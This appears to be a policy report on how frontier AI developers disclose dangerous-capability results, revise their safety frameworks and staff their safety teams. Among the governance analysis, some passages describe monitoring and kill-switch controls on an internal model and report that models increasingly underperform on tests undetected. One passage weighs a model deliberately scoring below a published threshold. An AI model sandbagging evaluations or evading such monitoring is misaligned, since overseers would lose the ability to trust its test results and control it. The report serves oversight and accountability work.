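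Less than eleven weeks after that card, GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High". GPT-6.2 Sol did not, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached "High", but doubted that the company's extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

Mowshowitz was much more critical of Anthropic, which concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. He reports that METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to have plausibly helped double the pace of progress. Although 1.9 is just below two, "plausibly" is a low standard, and a range that extends to three seems to meet it.

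Anthropic might reply that faster research doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power. That would be reasonable, but the argument's strength depends on how the company measures "progress". This case supports the criticism that flexible wording lets a company decide after the fact what its thresholds mean. Outsiders would have had little basis for the dispute without METR's number.

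The other companies disclose less about automated research. Google's framework includes critical levels for it. Meta has no separate risk domain for it, and xAI does not list it among the subjects in the introduction to the Grok 4.20 card.

| Risk | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Critical | Tested, but no threshold in its voluntary policy | Above alert threshold, below critical level | Acceptable residual risk | Assessed as a dual-use ability |
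| Biological weapons | High | Below second threshold | Critical level in framework | Acceptable residual risk | Assessed as a dual-use ability |
| Loss of control | Alignment tests, no level | Low risk | Tracked level in framework | Acceptable residual risk | Assessed as one of two main risks |
| Automated AI research | High | Below threshold, disputed | Critical levels in framework | No separate domain | Not listed in introduction |

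### Internal deployment and missing reports

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on internal use. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company tightened its controls on training and testing. When it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level, it also encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and arranged for alerts to go to staff who could stop the model. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before general internal use, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules.

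This is unusually concrete, and it describes past conduct as well as promises, but the section omits when internal use began, how many people had access and how much work the company paused. OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has deployed "externally" at the High level for self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier, and any summary of that model's risks under SB 53 would be confidential.

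Meta's verdict on Muse Spark covers the model's use in the Meta AI assistant, so readers cannot tell from it whether earlier use by Meta's own engineers was safe. Anthropic reports on Mythos 5.2's behaviour during pilot use, which can reveal problems that artificial tests miss.

Developers sometimes release a model without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without one in late March. Google published a card later in April, after people had been using the model for weeks. SB 53 now requires a report at or before the release of a new frontier model, so a similar delay today could break the law.

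Coverage of variants is less clear. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. California might require a separate report on a variant like that, depending on how the state interprets "substantially modified". OpenAI was more helpful with GPT-6 Astra, adding appendices to the card that cover two related models and an agent built on Astra.

### Scores across developers

Several groups have tried to measure disclosure more systematically. They reach different rankings, largely because they measure different things.

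*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on acceptable risk, defined the abilities that would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

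A framework is a set of promises, so this study can't show whether a company keeps them. A careful company with a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a thorough framework. Some companies, including Google and Meta, have since revised their frameworks. Still, the criteria are specific enough for a company to use as a list of things to add.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a much broader subject. It gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how open they are about matters such as training data, computing power, the model itself and its use after release. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14 each. The companies disclosed the least about training data, computing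 power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

The fall is worrying but hard to interpret. Some of it probably comes from new indicators that made the test harder and from the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The scores also measure transparency in general, so a company could lose many points for keeping its training data secret and still publish excellent evidence about biological weapons.

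The *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examines how complete model documentation is. It covers the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, which used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels. The paper also presents a scoring system that gives 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. Language models used it to score 50 models for less than $3 in total.

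xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers got less than 60%. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, false statements by models and child safety. The method is cheap enough to repeat with every new release, which is a real advantage in this field. But a language model that checks whether a section is complete can't tell whether the test in it was any good, and may overlook information that appears in an unexpected place.

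For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence about each company, and a panel of independent experts uses it to assign letter grades in several areas, including risk assessment. No company got an overall grade above C+ in the December 2025 edition. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which is part of the evidence for that edition, records what each company tested and how well it described its methods. One entry on cyberattacks lists eight challenges that cover reconnaissance, making and using tools, and avoiding detection, and gives the page numbers for the details.

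Reviewers can notice when a test looks thorough but measures the wrong thing, which a checklist may miss. But their grades are harder to reproduce than checklist scores. Two experts can disagree about how much a good biology test makes up for a poor one on loss of control, and a letter grade doesn't show that disagreement. The reviewers also rely heavily on what companies publish, so good private work may get little credit.

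xAI's results illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. It was among the best companies in the *AI Transparency Atlas* and joint last in the transparency index, in studies published within weeks of each other. A card that devotes most of its space to safety tests does well under a system that gives those tests a lot of weight, and poorly under one that also asks about data, computing power and use. IBM had the highest score in the transparency index, yet METR's comparison of safety frameworks in the same month did not include one from IBM. Someone who wants to know whether a company has good rules for dangerous models should start with Stelling and colleagues. The transparency index is more useful to a person interested in how a company trained its model or what people do with it.

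These studies can show that a company has disclosed little, but they don't measure how safe its models are. A low score is a good reason to ask the company questions. A high score is weaker evidence, since companies know the indexes' criteria and can write documents to meet them.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have three main reasons for leaving things out: detail can help criminals, spoil future tests or give away trade secrets.

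The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold details. A full account of how Astra attacked a browser would be a guide to attacking that browser. OpenAI also keeps parts of its Safeguards Report private because they could help people get around its protections. Publishing the details of a software flaw does much less harm after it is patched, so OpenAI could name the browser and operating system once their users are safe, which would let readers judge how hard the targets were. Biological details often stay dangerous for longer, because no similar fix protects people against a new way to make a pathogen.

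There is also good evidence for the concern that publishing tests could spoil them. Astra, for example, used a flaw it remembered from material it had seen before. If OpenAI published all of its newer questions and answers, they could end up in the next model's training data, and a high score would mean less. This justifies keeping many questions private, but not hiding the number of questions, the scoring method or a few retired examples. OpenAI publishes much of this for several of its tests.

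Trade secrets can explain why a company gives few details about its training methods, chips or internal experiments. Competitors could learn something from the 41 bugs in OpenAI's research code, for example, but it is less obvious what they would gain from knowing how long a test lasted, which safeguards were on, or when staff started using a model.

Many of the most useful missing facts have little to do with these concerns. Anthropic could state what feasibility score in its biology exercises would cross the next threshold without helping anyone make a weapon. Google could give a number for severe harm. Meta could report separately, at least in broad terms, what a model can do without safeguards and what risk remains with them in place.

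One serious argument against publishing the score that would cross a threshold is that a model might learn the number from its training data and deliberately stay below it. OpenAI's tests suggest that models are getting better at underperforming without being detected. A company worried about this could give the number to a regulator before testing and publish it with the results. This would reduce the risk for the model under test and still prevent the company from choosing a convenient threshold once it knew the score. OpenAI already compares Astra's debugging result with an indicative threshold for the High level, so publishing such comparisons is evidently possible.

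## How published commitments change between versions

By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its safety framework, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. To find out whether a company has become stricter, a reader has to compare the old and new texts or rely on the company's own account of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those accounts leave out.

### How the study works

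Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may".

For each commitment in an earlier version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted new commitments as additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. If a company strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

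Zhu next checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its general category but not the direction or substance of the change. If the account did not mention even the category, the change was silent. This gives two rates:

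- Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's first revision of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, made 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 57% on a strict count, which includes the partly announced ones, and 24% on a lenient count, which excludes them. Anyone could find all 42 changes, including the unannounced ones, by comparing the two documents.

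### What companies leave out

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies fully announced 36%, partly announced 34% and did not announce 30%. The share of silent changes is therefore 64% on the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and 30% on the lenient one, which doesn't. In one partly announced change, Microsoft went from promising a discussion of how to improve its framework every six months to promising one at least every twelve. Its changelog refers to "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't tell readers that the reviews became less frequent. SB 53 requires only an annual review, which may have given Microsoft a reason to do less.

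| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
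| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

An itemised account of a revision lists individual changes, while a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in a blog post. Itemised accounts had a strict rate of 61% and narrative accounts 70%, but with only eight revisions this difference could easily be due to chance. The content of the items matters more than their number. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six, but their strict rates were 86% and 48%.

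The most complete account of what changed is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu examined the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes, while the two prose accounts published with it left out two of the five on the strict reading. However, a redline marks a corrected comma as prominently as a deleted commitment, and it doesn't show whether a change makes a rule stricter.

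xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. One of them, in June 2026, replaced a numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK.

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This figure leaves out 173 additions, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including all the additions lowers the share to just under half of material changes. A framework can therefore gain many commitments while its existing ones become weaker.

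On the strict reading, which requires a changelog to make clear that a rule became weaker or stronger, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which only requires a mention of the general area of the change, they failed to disclose 33% and 30%. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hide bad news on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

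### Three changes in the wording

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped the "2x", replaced the dates with "historical rates" and removed the word "can". Google's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". The doubling was only an example, but it gave outsiders a rough idea of what "substantially" meant. Removing "can" may matter more, because a model that could accelerate research used to qualify before anyone used it that way, and the new wording applies only after the acceleration has happened.

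OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Version 2 has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change. OpenAI still uses outside testers, such as Irregular and SecureBio, but if it stopped, critics would have a much weaker promise to cite.

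Companies sometimes change a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which only corrected details such as punctuation or links. But in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text, still labelled version 1.1, that no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. The version number alone is therefore not enough to tell which models the framework covered.

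### Anthropic's move to version 3.0

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It promised to monitor a model's abilities during initial training. If those abilities reached the level that required the ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against model theft, Anthropic would pause training until the standard was in place.

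Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with a conditional promise. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development as needed. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

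In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

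The third reason is the strongest, because a promise doesn't protect anyone if nobody can keep it. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because the old policy could work without a definite answer. Anthropic wrote that it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases. The political argument depends on whether a pause by one careful company would reduce the danger or let less careful rivals take the lead. Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind.

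GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

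Zhu counted the largest change, the end of the unconditional pause, as announced. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its biggest revision. Although its account of the changes ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count, the longest in the study, it did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading. These included removing a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards, and moving promises about security audits to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53.

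That document's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but by the time Zhu collected the texts, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts them. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic "revised risk tiers" for all four risk categories to match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier text, readers cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. This is the Anthropic framework whose promises California can most clearly enforce, so its history matters more than that of the voluntary policy.

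Anthropic keeps a much better record of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding public safety goals introduced in Version 3.0. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal, set in February, was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all its bug bounty participants. The page keeps the target date of 1 January 2027 and records that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met a goal, but readers can still see what the goal originally was.

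### The retreat from promises to pause

In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the index urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns.

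The frameworks' wording supports the charge, most clearly for Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 revision added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

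Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The company can therefore treat a dangerous model as more acceptable because a rival has released a similar one. If several companies reason this way, the least careful may set the standard for the rest.

The case against Meta is weaker. Meta disclosed in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But under the old version Meta also had to reduce such a risk to moderate, and under the new one it can release only with strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. Zhu coded this change as mixed.

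Two companies have slowed down anyway, both after the index's evidence ends on 3 June. In August, OpenAI found that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a form of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident, so the framework was probably only part of the reason.

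Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the same announcement included a plan to rewrite the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI may well need better rules for models this capable, but a company that rewrites its rules at that point knows which ones would be inconvenient. A detailed account of the changes would help readers judge whether the new version is stricter.

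Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development, but still considered stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He hopes to formalize Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. Two days later, Anthropic's (2026) policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

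These decisions show that a company can hold back without an unconditional promise to do so. In April, Anthropic (2026) had amended its policy to make clear that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But when a company pauses at its own discretion, outsiders cannot accuse it of breaking a promise if it later resumes.

### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. All of the reliability checks also used Claude models. These models may share blind spots, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

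Two of these models independently coded a sample of 50 cases. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. Still, the models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

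The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

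Eight revisions is also a very small sample, and two of Anthropic's account for 42% of the changes. The finding that companies say less about weakenings than about strengthenings rests on only 54 strengthenings, and four of the eight revisions contained four or fewer. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them is better supported. The models' judgments of direction closely matched Zhu's, and the share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out.

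Zhu has no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Banks or drug companies might do no better when they summarize changes to their policies. The rates also count every change equally. If a company ended its promise to pause and made three small edits, announcing only the end of the promise would give it a strict rate of 75%. Announcing only the edits would give it a rate of 25% but leave its readers much worse informed.

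Despite these weaknesses, the study gives good evidence that companies' accounts of what changed are a poor substitute for comparing the texts, but much weaker evidence about which company is most open.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days and the EU Code requires a changelog, but both can be general. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. This sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, but it contains no evidence that the law helped.

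The proposal would require little work from companies, since they already have both versions and know what they meant to change. They could still weaken a rule for a good reason. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because rushed tests were worse. Readers can see what changed and why, even if they disagree with the decision.

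A harder problem is that the company would decide which changes are material. SB 53 does not define the term, and a company could omit an embarrassing change from the list by calling it a clarification. Developers might also write vaguer commitments to have fewer changes to report. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but a redline does not show the direction of a change, which the proposed list is supposed to include. It would also mark almost all the text in a complete rewrite such as Anthropic's version 3.0.

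The best rule would therefore combine a redline with a short list of material changes. Readers could use the list to see what to look for and the redline to check that the company had left nothing out. Regulators should also require companies to keep every earlier version online, because otherwise the public cannot check the redline or the list. New York's new office may be able to require all of this without waiting for the legislature, through its power to consider further publication duties.

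## What is known about safety staffing and what would need to be disclosed

Companies need people to carry out the tests, safeguards and reviews they promise in their safety frameworks. Outsiders know very little about how many people each developer employs for this work, or whether the number is rising. The evidence consists of a survey question that only one company answered with a number, and a few estimates based on limited public information.

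### What the companies disclosed

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the name, mission and approximate number of technical staff of any team that focuses mainly on technical AI safety research. Staff were to be reported in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). Companies were to count only researchers and research engineers, each once, under their main team. The institute also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, from longer-term research, such as studying how a model works internally.

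Five of the nine companies in the index completed the survey. The Chinese developer Z.ai was the only one to give a staff number, "10+", for its Safety Center. Z.ai described the centre's work as immediate product safety, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone at the company does longer-term research.

OpenAI named the leaders of its Safety Systems and Alignment groups and listed eight subteams and projects, including dangerous capability evaluations and interpretability. Anthropic named four areas of work, added "and more", and supplied links. Meta named two teams. None of the three gave staff numbers, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank, although it answered other questions in detail.

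A list of teams shows that someone is responsible for a subject, and readers may notice if a team later disappears. But readers cannot tell from the list whether a team has three people or eighty.

The other four companies, including xAI, did not return the survey. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommended that it build a substantial one. The finding is based on public evidence, and xAI could have challenged it by answering the survey question.

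System cards and safety frameworks, the companies' main documents, don't usually include safety headcounts, and none of the four legal regimes requires companies to disclose them.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Without regular figures on how much the team received, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had fallen behind on its pledge, or by how much.

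### Outside estimates

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, based on a count Olson called a rough estimate. Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

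According to Mentat, the column doesn't define a safety role, and Olson's counting method is undisclosed. The figure of 373 may therefore cover only researchers, or it may also include the engineers who build filters and the staff who investigate abuse. If it includes them, the number of researchers must be much smaller than 373.

Safety staffing also differs widely among the companies in the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both figures come from the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The percentage may already be out of date. Mentat also mentions a report, published three days later, that OpenAI planned to almost double its total workforce in 2026. If it did so without hiring anyone for safety, the share of its staff working on safety would fall by almost half.

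A 2025 estimate for the whole AI safety field put about 600 FTEs at 67 active organisations working on technical safety, and another 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

Readers soon found problems with the list. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. Another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. One research organisation appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Another reader noticed that the compiler's figures for past years had gone up since a 2022 version of the estimate, and suggested that the current total might also be too low, with the true number perhaps 1.5 or 2 times as high. The compiler acknowledged that the method could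 miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

The estimate's growth figures are even less reliable. The 2022 version counted about 300 technical FTEs, so the field seems to have doubled in three years, but part of the increase came from adding organisations to the list. To estimate earlier years, the compiler assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff therefore appear in the data from 2010, when the company was founded.

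Estimates like these can show that technical AI safety employs hundreds of people, or perhaps a thousand or so, rather than tens of thousands. But if an estimate for one company may be off by ten people, it can't reveal a cut of five, so nobody can use it to check whether that company is keeping its promises.

Job advertisements are another public source. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, classified the open roles at several developers in early March. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. The analysis did not report a separate share for safety, so the research figures may include both jobs improving models' abilities and jobs making them safer.

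Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings show which jobs a company wants to fill, not whom it employs. Twenty open roles could belong to a large, growing team or to one that does not exist yet, and one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Many safety vacancies could mean that a company is expanding its safety work or that its safety staff keep leaving. To tell which, a reader needs the numbers of current staff and departures, which only the company has.

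### Why one percentage misleads

Suppose an AI company has 4,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are technical. The technical staff include 60 alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and 90 safeguards engineers, who build filters and monitoring systems. Another 150 people, whom the company does not class as technical, work in trust and safety, where they deal with fraud, harassment and other abuse by users.

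The company could truthfully publish any of these figures as its safety share:

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 60 | All 4,000 staff | 1.5% |
| Alignment researchers and safeguards engineers | 150 | All 4,000 staff | 3.75% |
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 1,000 technical staff | 6% |
| All three groups | 300 | All 4,000 staff | 7.5% |
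| Alignment researchers and safeguards engineers | 150 | 1,000 technical staff | 15% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, although every row describes the same company and staff. A press officer would probably choose 15%, and a critic 1.5%. Olson's 3.4% comes without a definition, so readers can't tell which row it most resembles or safely compare it with a figure that a company publishes about itself.

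A percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the company hired 2,000 salespeople, the 3.75% in the table would fall to 2.5% even if no safety workers left. This may be happening in the industry, because Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work grew in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A falling safety share at either company might therefore mainly reflect its commercial success.

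For severe risks, it is more useful to compare the number of people who make models safer with the number who make them more capable. Suppose the company has 60 alignment researchers and 400 technical staff who train more powerful models, a ratio of 15 to 100. If it hired six more alignment researchers and 200 more people to train models over the next year, it could announce that alignment research had grown by 10%, even though the ratio had dropped to 11 to 100.

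### What a usable disclosure would contain

The raw numbers are more useful than any ratio, because readers can calculate whichever ratio suits their question. The company in the example could publish a table like this one once a year:

| Function | FTEs a year ago | Joined | Left | FTEs now | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 70 | 12 | 22 | 60 | 15 |
| Safeguards engineering | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
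| Trust and safety | 140 | 30 | 20 | 150 | 5 |
| Total | 270 | 82 | 52 | 300 | 40 |

Readers who saw only the totals would learn that safety staff had grown by 11%. The rows show that alignment research had shrunk by 14% and that 22 people had left a group of 70. The explanation may be harmless, such as a project that ended, but a journalist or regulator would know to ask for it.

Alongside the table, the company should describe what each function does, state whether the counts include contractors, and explain how it counts people with more than one job. The Future of Life Institute's rule of counting everyone once, under their main team, is easy to apply and prevents double counting, but it leaves out part-time contributions. If 200 engineers on other teams each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do the work of 20 full-time people, but none of them would be counted as safety staff.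 A company could add a rough estimate of this work in a separate row, so that it isn't mixed with the count of dedicated staff.

Companies should also explain departures, because resignations, dismissals and transfers to other teams all reduce the number of safety staff but suggest different problems. If a company dissolves a team, it should disclose where the team's members and duties went. OpenAI could have kept every remaining member of the Superalignment team and still had nobody whose main job was the problem the team was set up to solve, and a company-wide headcount would not have revealed that.

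Safety staff also need money and computing power. The share of computing power a company gives to safety research is informative because researchers need to run experiments on large models, and they compete for chips with colleagues who train new models or serve customers. But the company should report safety research separately from the routine running of safeguards. Suppose it uses 2% of its computing power for safety research and 6% for filters that check customers' messages. If it reported only a combined 8% for safety, the figure would mostly reflect how many customers it had.

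Budgets raise a similar problem. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI pointed to its non-profit foundation's pledge to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core area. This money may pay for valuable work, such as independent testing, but it is not the budget of OpenAI's own safety teams, and the foundation's larger commitment also covers health and curing disease. A disclosure should therefore list grants to outsiders separately from internal spending.

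Finally, the company should state which of these people, if any, can delay a release, because sixty researchers who can only give advice could have less influence on a launch than five who can stop it.

### Precedents and proposals

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires X to report its number of moderators by language. The staffing rule, in Article 42, applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every six months, these platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

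The breakdown by language works well because it matches staff to a need. A moderator who can't read Dutch is of little use for Dutch posts. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a breakdown by the risks in their own frameworks. A reader who knows that OpenAI rates its newest model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology could then ask whether the number of people working on each risk made sense. A total for all safety staff wouldn't show whether a company had fifty cybersecurity specialists and one biologist.

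Moderators are easier to count than AI safety staff because their jobs are usually easier to identify. But the precedent shows that large technology companies can publish staffing figures regularly, and that an official template can settle many disagreements about definitions in advance.

The EU Code's call for appropriate resources is much less specific, although it gives staff, money, information and computing power as examples. "Appropriate" is reasonable wording for a rule that covers companies of very different sizes, but a company can judge its own resources appropriate without telling the public what they are. The AI Office can ask for more information, so it may learn the figures long before anyone else does.

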